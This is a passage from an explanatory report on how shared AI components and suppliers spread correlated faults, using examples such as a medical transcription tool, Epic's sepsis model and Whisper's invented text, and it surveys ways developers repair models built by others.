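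Each firm would nevertheless choose the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 1.460 | 1.415 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.565 | 1.450 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both use it they each get 1.450, less than the 1.460 they would each get if both kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this problem arises more generally. Under fairly mild conditions on how rankings vary, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it lowers the total value of the people they hire.

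The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, an error rate below 4% would make sharing better for both firms. The result also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't apply directly to transcription, where one clinic getting a good transcript doesn't stop another from getting one. It is most relevant to hiring, lending and admissions.

### Rejected everywhere

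Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the effect on firms, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) considered the effect on applicants in *Picking on the Same Person*. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to others, but this helps little if they all use the same system. To measure how much failures concentrate on the same people, Bommasani and colleagues divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example of the three transcription tools, this ratio is 5% / 0.0125% = 400 if the fault is fully shared and 1 if the errors are independent.

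In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data consistently had higher ratios. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems that shared a pre-trained model, and the degree of concentration depended considerably on how developers had adapted the model. Two products with the same base model therefore won't necessarily make the same errors.

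Products with different base models may still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

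Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Similar training data is one possible reason. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same error if the key is wrong. The leaderboard results alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

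Correlated errors also affect the common practice of using one model to grade another. A grader that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. If the transcription company used a second language model to check its summaries, it should measure how often the checker catches known errors, because buying the checker from a different company does not make its errors independent of the first model's.

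### Mapping the suppliers

Customers can't easily find out which suppliers their products have in common. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to chart supplier relationships. The researchers started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. They used a language model to extract from the more than 13,000 resulting documents which organisations had dealings with each other and of what kind. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

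Google had dealings with the most organisations, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same five came first, in a slightly different order, when only supply links were counted. The chip manufacturer TSMC was not in the top 15 on either count, but it ranked first on a measure that estimates how far upstream each organisation is. A supplier can therefore be critical without having many direct customers, if its few customers supply many others.

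The map also includes indirect routes to the same supplier. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft, and IBM rented models from OpenAI for some of its own clients. A client that bought services from both IBM and Microsoft to avoid relying on one supplier could still have depended on OpenAI through both.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each company's share of the links and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same sum. For example, two companies with half the links each give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Although 1,204 companies had links involving models, those links were as concentrated as if 27.6 companies had equal shares. For chips and computing power, the equivalent number was 18.4, out of 740 companies.

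These figures partly reflect how the researchers searched. All 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 whose names they had typed into Google, and searching for a company every month for four years is bound to turn up more links to it. The sources were mostly in English, the searches used San Francisco as their location, and confidential contracts and many paywalled articles are missing. A link can represent a reported dealing of any size, so a press release about a small partnership can count as much as a contract that a company could not survive without. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is densest around the large model developers. Individual links seem fairly reliable, since a manual check of 50 confirmed 45 in full and found only one clear error, while the sources for the other four could not be checked.

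The evidence that concentration is rising is weaker. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the share of links held by the best-connected tenth of companies trended upward, as did a standard measure of inequality. But a third measure, the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same level of concentration, also rose, which indicates less concentration. Many small companies joined the network during this period, which could have pushed the measures in opposite directions.

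### What sharing gains

Specialised suppliers can do work that their customers cannot. Anthropic reports that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and that internal, external and government testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The transcription company could not do anything comparable. If a shared speech service reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%, patients whose clinics use only one tool are better off, even though all the tools that use the service now fail on the same 2% of visits.

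Independent failures are spread over more cases than shared ones. If three transcription tools each fail independently on 5% of visits, at least one of them fails on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of visits. If the tools fully share a fault, they all fail on the same 5%. Independence helps when someone compares the tools or can switch to another one, but if every clinic accepts what its own tool produces, the total number of wrong transcripts is the same either way.

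A supplier can also repair a hosted component for everyone at once. Anthropic trained a new safety filter during the Fable 5 suspension, and every user had it from the day access resumed. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and that side effect reached every customer too. When LAION cleaned its list of images, by contrast, everyone with a copy had to clean it separately.

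## When does a component fault become a safety failure?

A component can be faulty for years without hurting anyone. When the transcription tool's speech service gets the name of a medicine wrong, the patient comes to harm only if the wrong name reaches the medical record and somebody acts on it before anyone corrects it. The risk therefore depends on the component and on how soon people at the clinic use the summary, how carefully they read it, and which other programs copy it.

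### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out an influential theory of how small faults turn into disasters. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the theory and adapt it to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Perrow distinguishes ordinary component failures, in which one part breaks and the operators can see what happened, from system accidents, in which several events interact in a way the operators cannot follow at the time. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

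Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can act. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions have both properties. Dams and railways are tightly coupled, but people can understand how their parts interact. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom stops the others.

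Adding safety equipment does not always help, because each addition is another part that can interact with the rest. If the transcription company added a second language model to correct the summaries, that model might replace a rare medicine's name with a common one. Reorganising has drawbacks too, because in Perrow's theory central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control does the reverse.

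Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations run dangerous technology for long periods without a major accident. Karl Weick found that they put safety first, train constantly (often with simulations), keep spare capacity, and encourage people to report problems. They also avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting staff on the spot make decisions while everyone shares the same goals and procedures. Spare capacity helps less when the spares share a component, as when two transcription tools use the same speech service.

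Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by considering time. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may not matter if the expected wait is longer than the system's life. But reliable organisations can deteriorate through "practical drift", in which staff gradually stop following written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. A doctor who checks every summary closely in the first month may sign them after a glance by the sixth, because they have nearly always been right. If an update then makes the speech service worse, the clinic no longer has the protection its procedures describe.

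Perrow's theory is hard to test because its defenders can always say that a system with no accidents so far will eventually have one. It is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting when either will fail.

### Scoring the transcription tool

Williams and Yampolskiy turn these ideas into a checklist for AI systems. The user chooses a target, which is something the AI can affect, and then rates how likely people are to intervene in time, using four factors. Time delay is how long an output takes to affect the target. Observability, rated from 0 to 5, is how well people can see what the system is doing. Human attention is how often somebody checks the system. Correctability, also rated from 0 to 5, is how easily people can fix a failure or switch to something else.

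The user then rates coupling and complexity and looks up the risk of a system accident in a table. If coupling is low, the risk is low for simple or moderately complex interactions and medium for complex ones. As interactions become more complex, the risk rises from low to medium to high if coupling is medium, and from medium to high to catastrophic if coupling is high. Separate ratings cover how much damage an accident could do and to whom.

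The table below gives one plausible scoring of the transcription tool, with the patient's record as the target. In the version without review, prescribing software also reads the summary as soon as it enters the record.

| | A doctor reviews each summary first | The summary enters the record automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Minutes to hours | Seconds |
| Observability | 3 | 1 |
| Human attention | Every visit | After a complaint, perhaps weeks later |
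| Correctability | 4 | 2 |
| Coupling | Low | High |
| Complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Risk of a system accident | Low | High |

The components are the same in both columns. A doctor who reviews the draft can correct a wrong medicine name before it goes on a prescription. Without that review, the name may already be on a prescription when somebody notices the error.

Several of these scores are matters of judgement. Williams and Yampolskiy define observability in one place as how visible the signs of an accident are, and in another as how well people understand the AI's inner workings. The first definition justifies a 3, because the doctor was present at the visit and can spot a false statement. Both versions should probably score 1 under the second definition.

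They also admit that complexity is subjective, because a process that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. If the clinic rated the tool as complex because either of its two models could change without notice, the risks would become medium and catastrophic. The coupling score depends on whether doctors read the summaries before signing them, and if they don't, the first column soon resembles the second.

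Even a careful user can miss a danger. In a worked example, Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could cause at most a few hundred dollars in damage. They later added a note about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics.

The checklist is still useful because low scores point to specific remedies. The remedy is monitoring if an AI acts quickly and people seldom watch it, and a backup without AI if people cannot easily correct the system or take it offline. A clinic could keep summaries as drafts until a doctor approves them, and make sure doctors can still write notes by hand during an outage.

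Requiring people to pay attention does not ensure that they will. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing its path. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged. US accident investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods. A medical transcription tool with a single "approve all" button would have a similar weakness. Making the doctor confirm each medicine and dose would make the review harder to skip.

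### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so hospitals that didn't test it themselves depended largely on Epic's tests.

Researchers usually measure such a model's discrimination, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. In outside tests, Epic's model scored from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Several of these tests, including a 2021 study by Wong, Otles and colleagues, found that the model performed poorly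 and fell short of Epic's own results.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The model could therefore score well on past records while telling doctors little they did not already know. Epic had also compared its predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis, and the model may have transferred badly between hospitals.

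In 2022, Epic released a revised model that addressed these criticisms and that each hospital could fine-tune on its own past patients. Epic reported discrimination of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. Each health system had first fine-tuned the new model. It calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers excluded scores calculated after a patient met the criteria for sepsis. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

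| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them and missed 16, along with flagging about 163 patients who did not have sepsis. To catch one case in the 12 hours before it developed, doctors would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

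These figures also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic warns that scores in the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Catching 60% of cases required a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or receive far more alerts than it expected, even though the software was working as designed.

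The study's limits could make the model look better than it is. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered tests and antibiotics, so it left out patients whom nobody treated. An alert might also have prompted those orders and so helped make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives.

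A missed case does little harm if a nurse notices the patient's condition anyway. The new model typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms may matter more, because staff who have dismissed twenty of them may dismiss the next alert even if it is correct. A hospital can learn how serious this problem is only by studying its own alerts and how its staff respond to them.

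### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper transcribes most speech well but sometimes adds sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens, using interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's service.

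When Whisper transcribes the same recording twice, it tends to repeat ordinary mistakes, but invented text usually changes. The researchers therefore ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, looked for passages that differed between the runs and were longer than the true transcript, and checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since their method missed invented text that was the same in both runs.

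In 38% of the transcripts with invented text, the addition was potentially harmful. Some additions described violence, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated video presenters or gave website addresses. When one speaker described a viral illness, Whisper added that the person had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics". A doctor reading this might not recognise it as a transcription error, because the sentence is fluent and fits the subject.

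Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Long pauses are a likely reason for the difference, as they made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the control group's. When pauses and other characteristics were analyzed together, pauses and the number of words predicted invented text, but the remaining effect of aphasia was not statistically significant.

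A 1% rate of invented text per segment can still affect many visits. A ten-minute visit contains about 60 ten-second segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 45% of these visits (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) would contain some. This is only an illustration, because invented text may cluster in a few recordings and a medical product may remove silences before transcription.

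OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where mistakes could have serious consequences, but companies built medical products on it. A warning from an upstream developer protects patients only if the companies downstream act on it. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla, which had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that the tool had been used in about seven million visits and that a second company, Hint Health, had added Whisper to its product. The study by Koenecke and colleagues did not test either product, so its rates may not apply to them.

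When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, which they credited to recent updates to Whisper. Services from five competing companies invented nothing comparable on the same segments, so the researchers called this an OpenAI-specific problem. However, they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services could have failed on different ones.

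A later audit by the same group, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this objection. It tested six services on 6,185 longer segments. The audit confirmed that Whisper invented text in 56 segments, or at least 0.9%, and 53 of these involved people with aphasia. It found no invented text from the other services. The transcripts dated from October 2023, so the audit doesn't cover newer models.

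Mei and colleagues also explain why a standard test can miss the problem. Word error rate is the number of substituted, added and missing words divided by the number of words actually spoken. In a visit of 1,000 words, an invented ten-word sentence raises the rate by one percentage point, as much as ten harmless one-word errors would. A company that chose its speech service by word error rate alone could pick the one whose mistakes are more dangerous.

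### Newer speech models

OpenAI's models are not the only ones that invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several newer models on recordings of noise, for which the correct output was no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also put together the test set.

Whisper itself still invents text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the large-v3 version on clips without speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. An earlier study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found a rate of 40.3% for the same version on its own set of sounds. These rates are much higher than those from the interviews because the clips contained no speech,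 and they do not measure how often a recording of a doctor's visit would produce invented text.

According to Zolkepli, the part of Whisper that writes the text works like a language model. When the audio provides little information, it continues with whatever text is likely, and it has had little training in writing nothing. Test data can hide this fault. Only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection cut to the parts where people speak, produced a clear failure, compared with 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut and noisier. If the transcription company tested its speech service on trimmed recordings, it would probably miss failures that occur while a doctor examines a patient in silence.

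Training a speech recognition model not to invent words during silence can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, fine-tuned on Malay speech and non-speech sounds, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips. But it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an original Whisper model. In a clinic, such a model could miss a patient's quiet "no" when the doctor asks about allergies. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), another modified version, invented nothing harmful on the recordings from the study by Koenecke and colleagues, but it fell into repetitive loops on ten of them.

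### Software of unknown origin

Makers of medical devices have long had to deal with software they did not write. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical-device software first published in 2006, calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers ready-made software that was not developed for the device and older software without adequate development records. A pre-trained model would usually fit this description. The standard allows manufacturers to use SOUP if they take certain precautions, which are easier to apply to some models than to others.

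| What the manufacturer has to do | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the supplier and exact version | Possible, using a hash of the files | Only as precisely as the provider names its versions |
| State what the software must do, and how well | Possible for error rates on chosen cases, but not for every input | The same |
| State what hardware and other software it needs | Possible, including the tokeniser and number format | The provider decides |
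| Check the supplier's list of known faults | Often no such list exists | Often limited to faults the provider has announced |
| Assess changes before adopting them | Possible, because the old files still work | Only if the provider gives notice and keeps the old version available |

The requirements about records and versions transfer well to open-weight models. Those in the second and fourth rows are harder to apply because someone must be able to define correct behaviour and describe departures from it. A manufacturer can require a library to reject any dose above a certain limit, but a requirement to "transcribe speech correctly" does not specify the right output for each recording. A supplier can list Whisper's tendency to invent text as a known fault, but cannot say which recordings will trigger it or promise that the next version will be free of it.

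Aviation has a similar difficulty because its main software standard, DO-178C, expects developers of critical software to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and no one can do this with a model's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which relies on evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance under defined conditions. A company that buys a pre-trained model can usually supply only the evidence about performance.

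US medical regulators let a manufacturer describe changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This suits a manufacturer that trains its own model. The transcription company could not do this for a hosted model that the provider might change at any time.

Dobbe instead draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. In this approach, a manufacturer first identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to harm in bad conditions, and then designs constraints to prevent them. For the transcription tool, one hazard is a record that lists a medicine the patient does not take. A suitable constraint is to require a clinician to confirm each medicine before it enters the record. This works without anyone reading the model's weights, whether the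 error came from poisoned data, a serving bug or a noisy room.

The clinician then becomes part of the safety system and needs the means to do the job. Dobbe lists four conditions for any person or program controlling a process: a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate understanding of the process. The clinician wants an accurate record and can edit the draft. Checking a doubtful sentence requires the recording, so a company that immediately deletes recordings removes a safeguard, even if it has good privacy reasons. The clinician must also know that the tool can invent fluent sentences during pauses, because someone who expects only misspelt words will not look for invented sentences. Omissions are harder to guard against, since a clinician can confirm each medicine in a summary without noticing that one is missing.

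## Can a developer repair a component built by someone else?

A clinician who corrects a wrong medicine name protects that patient, but the speech service may make the same mistake at the next visit. To prevent that, somebody has to change the component, which is much easier when the fault is in code than in weights.

If an open-source library misreads British dates, an engineer can find the line that reads dates, change it and run the library's tests. The change can only affect how the library handles inputs that reach that line. The engineer can use the corrected copy straight away and offer the change to the library's maintainers.

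A model's weights have no single faulty line for a developer to correct, and training away one error can cause another. Suppose a tiny model decides whether a sentence names a medicine that the patient takes. It gives 1.5 points for a mention of a medicine and 0.5 for a mention of a relative, and it lists the medicine if the total is above 1. "I take aspirin" scores 1.5, so the model correctly lists aspirin. "My mother takes aspirin" scores 2, so the model wrongly lists aspirin for the patient. Training on that sentence alone until it scores 0 lowers both weights by 1, to 0.5 and −0.5, because both contributed to the score. "I take aspirin" then scores only 0.5, and the model leaves out a medicine the patient takes.

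More generally, let a model's score be the sum of its inputs times its weights. The smallest change to the weights that moves the score of an input **a** by *d* also moves the score of another input **b** by

*d* × (**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**).

Here that is −2 × 1/2 = −1. The side effect disappears only if the two inputs have nothing in common. An engineer can see that changing only the second weight, to −1.5, would be a better repair for the tiny model. Nobody can find such a repair by looking at billions of weights, so developers have to include examples of the behaviour they want to keep.

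### Dispersed control

Developers cannot repair the effects of some upstream changes. Hopkins and colleagues use the term dispersed control for chains in which no single organisation controls the whole process that makes a component. In their formal definition, *h*ᵥ is again the operation that produces component *v* from its parents. Dispersed control exists at *v* if somebody could change the operations behind its ancestors, up to *m* steps away, in a way that no available choice of *h*ᵥ would restore *v*'s original behaviour.

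Almost any chain meets this definition, since a supplier could replace its model with one that returns blank text. Whether a chain meets it also depends on what the downstream developer can do. A company that could train its own speech model from scratch could reverse any change to the speech service. A more useful question is whether the developer can reverse a particular change.

If the speech service starts writing "milligrams" instead of "mg", the transcription company can convert the word back with one line of code. But suppose an update makes the service drop very short answers. A patient who answered "no" to a question about allergies then gets the same transcript as one who answered "yes". Fine-tuning the summarising model can't recover the answer, because it is no longer in the model's input. The company would have to send the original recordings to another service.

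For faults that are repairable, a developer has roughly six options.

| Repair | What the developer needs | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fault and wait | An example that shows the fault | The cause, for everyone who adopts the new version | Products that had adapted to the fault |
| Return to an older version | The old files, or a provider that still runs them | Faults that came with the update | Whatever the update had improved |
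| Replace the component | A substitute, and time to test it | Faults the substitute does not share | Cases that only the old component got right |
| Fine-tune | The weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, and correct examples | Errors like those in the examples | Behaviour the examples do not cover |
| Edit or unlearn | The weights | One fact, or the influence of some of the training data | Related knowledge, and sometimes unrelated knowledge |
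| Filter inputs or outputs | Control over what enters and leaves the model | Errors that a program can recognise | Good outputs that resemble bad ones |

### Reporting the fault and waiting

Reporting a fault requires the least access, but the developer may not know which component to report. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language* (2022) examined 984 bugs in software that reuses 11 popular language models. It describes the bugs as hard to locate because developers often don't know how the models work inside.

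Problems that involve pre-trained models also seem to stay open longer. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul et al., 2025) compared 401 closed reports about such models with 401 about other matters, all from the same 27 open-source projects. The model reports took 40 days to close on average, and the others took 26. The slowest model report took 1,260 days, and the slowest of the others took 507. Complaints about performance and output quality averaged 79 days, and those about training and evaluation averaged 202.

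Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, summarise the earlier result as showing that bugs in pre-trained models persist longer than other defects. That goes a little beyond the data, since the reports also included questions and feature requests, although the mix was similar in both groups. The statistical evidence is also modest, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, in a one-sided test for longer times on the model side. A few very slow cases can also raise an average a lot.

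These reports went to the projects that use the models, whose developers could often work around a problem. A model's publisher may take longer, or may have moved on to a newer model and never reply.

### When a better model makes a product worse

If the supplier does respond, the repair usually comes in an update that also changes other behaviour. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. Out of 100 cases, it might fix 5 of the 10 that the old version got wrong but break 3 of the 90 (3.3%) that the old version got right. Doctors who have learned that the tool is reliable on common medicines and weak on rare ones may not check its output on the common ones, where some of the new errors could be.

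Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the newly broken cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, which is 3% in this example. Retraining alone can cause negative flips. Two copies of the image model ResNet-152, trained from different random starting weights, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of cases and fix as many. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image model, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 broke 3% of cases.

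Yan and colleagues tried to reduce these flips by changing how the new model learns. For each training example *i*, they added a penalty of

(*α* + *βc*ᵢ) × ½‖new(*x*ᵢ) − old(*x*ᵢ)‖²,

where new(*x*ᵢ) and old(*x*ᵢ) are the two models' scores for every possible label, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The new model therefore has more reason to imitate the old one where the old one was correct. On ImageNet, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. On a dataset of plants and animals, flips fell from 7.77% to 2.71% and errors rose from 41.06% to 41.78%.

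Giving extra weight to examples that the old model got right worked much less well, and on the second dataset it increased flips to 11.07%. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced flips more than the penalty did, to 1.70% on ImageNet, but it required 187 million weights instead of 12 million.

The old and new models in these tests had the same design and training data, so the old model was about as accurate as the new one. The figures show that a developer can prevent most flips between equally good models, but they don't show how much of a real improvement would remain with the penalty. The method suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, better than models that write summaries. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A customer of a hosted model can't apply any of these methods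 to the provider's updates, because the provider does the training.

### Returning to an older version

A developer who finds that an update has caused harm can restore the old version if it still exists. This is the quickest repair, and the developer is already familiar with the old version's faults. In 2025, OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Developers who use open-weight models and libraries need only a saved copy, but the provider of a hosted model decides how long the old version stays available.

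Going back also undoes the update's improvements. In the example above, it would repair 3 cases and break 5. If the update had closed a security hole, going back would reopen it. The company may also have changed its other components to suit the new version.

To repair a model someone else built, developers first need to know which version they were using. Yasmin and colleagues found that few projects record this. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found 539 models in open-source projects, and only 86 had any sign of a version in their names.

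### Replacing the component

A developer can replace a model without its maker's cooperation, but has to find a substitute and repeat most of the testing. Two models can have different faults, so replacing a model is likely to cause more negative flips than updating it.

To see how often developers do this, Banyongrakkul and colleagues collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use models from Hugging Face. They listed the models named in each release's code and compared each release with the one before it. After excluding releases from before a project used any model, they had 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 projects. They tracked the same projects' libraries for comparison.

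| | Pre-trained models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Total changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements with a different component | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a new version | Not measured | 38.9% |

Developers changed models a little over a third as often as they changed libraries, and they mostly added new models while keeping the old ones. Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. A project that keeps adding models has more to check when something goes wrong.

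The bottom row matters most for repairs. Developers usually repair a library by moving to a corrected version, and their project's manifest records the change. New weights released under an old model name leave the project's code unchanged, so the study could not count them. Models may therefore change more often than the first row suggests, without their users choosing the change.

Developers gave reasons for only 328 of the 1,426 model changes. Just 4 of these were about inconsistent or poor output, while 107 were about inadequate testing. In many of those 107 cases, developers added a second model to check the first. When developers replaced a model, the most common reason was limited computing resources. One project switched from the "small" version of Whisper to the "tiny" version to save disk space.

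Developers may have replaced faulty models without recording why, but the reasons they did record suggest that they seldom replace a model to fix a fault. The sample also leaves out hosted models and model names kept in configuration files, and it favours mature, active projects, which probably maintain their models better than most.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets a developer correct an open-weight model without waiting for its publisher. The transcription company could collect visits in which the summary omitted a dose, write correct summaries and train the model on them. It should also include visits that the model already summarizes well, for the same reason that the tiny model above needed "I take aspirin" among its examples.

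Recent results show that developers can repair a component built by someone else, but that the repair can also do damage. Zolkepli described a version of Whisper, fine-tuned on Malay speech and other sounds, that wrote far fewer words during silence but missed more short phrases. In bird experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, developers could reverse an upstream choice by retraining only a model's last layer, but they lost accuracy or fairness.

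A developer can correct only the errors it has examples of, and a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on data that doesn't include its trigger. Preparing the examples is also slow, specialised work. Among the reports in *From Release to Adoption*, requests to retrain or fine-tune a model to make it more accurate stayed open longest.

### Editing and unlearning

In model editing, a developer tries to correct one fact by changing a small number of weights, without ordinary training. If a medicine's maximum dose has changed, the developer would try to find the weights that most affect the model's answer and adjust them until it gives the new figure. Many editing methods have high reported success rates, but researchers have since questioned the tests behind them.

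*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) selected questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the models to correct them, and then asked the questions again as an ordinary user would. Every editing method did significantly worse than on the specialised tests that researchers use for editing. Scores also fell when questions from those tests were asked in this ordinary way, so the new questions were not the only cause. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that this happens because editing finds the easiest way to produce the desired answer, which may be a shortcut that has little to do with the question's meaning. A model edited to correct a drug's maximum dose could state the new dose when asked directly and still approve a prescription that exceeds it.

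Edits can also damage a model's other abilities. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) cites one study in which changing 1% of a model's weights made it much worse at other tasks. In another, a few edits made the model's writing less coherent and reduced its results on some tasks to little better than guessing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions whether the usual tests measure such side effects correctly. A developer therefore can't rely on published scores to show that a method works or that it leaves other abilities intact.

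Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain training data, such as the notes of a patient who has withdrawn consent. The dependable way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. The transcription company can repeat its own fine-tuning without that patient's notes, but it can't retrain the base model. For large models, researchers instead adjust the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

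It is hard to tell whether a model has unlearned a fact, because a model that no longer repeats the fact may still contain it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises the usual tests. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply the word "unlearning" to language models too freely, and cites studies reporting that unlearning failed after somebody stored the weights at lower precision or trained the model further on harmless text.

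Unlearning can also remove too much. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes the intended loss from damage to other knowledge in the same field and damage to unrelated knowledge. If the company made its model forget one patient's diabetes notes, the model might become worse at summarising other patients' diabetes, or at tasks unrelated to medicine. The paper tries to predict the damage before unlearning begins by comparing the data to be forgotten with the data on which the model should still do well. A reliable prediction would let developers abandon a harmful attempt before running it.

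### Filters and correction layers

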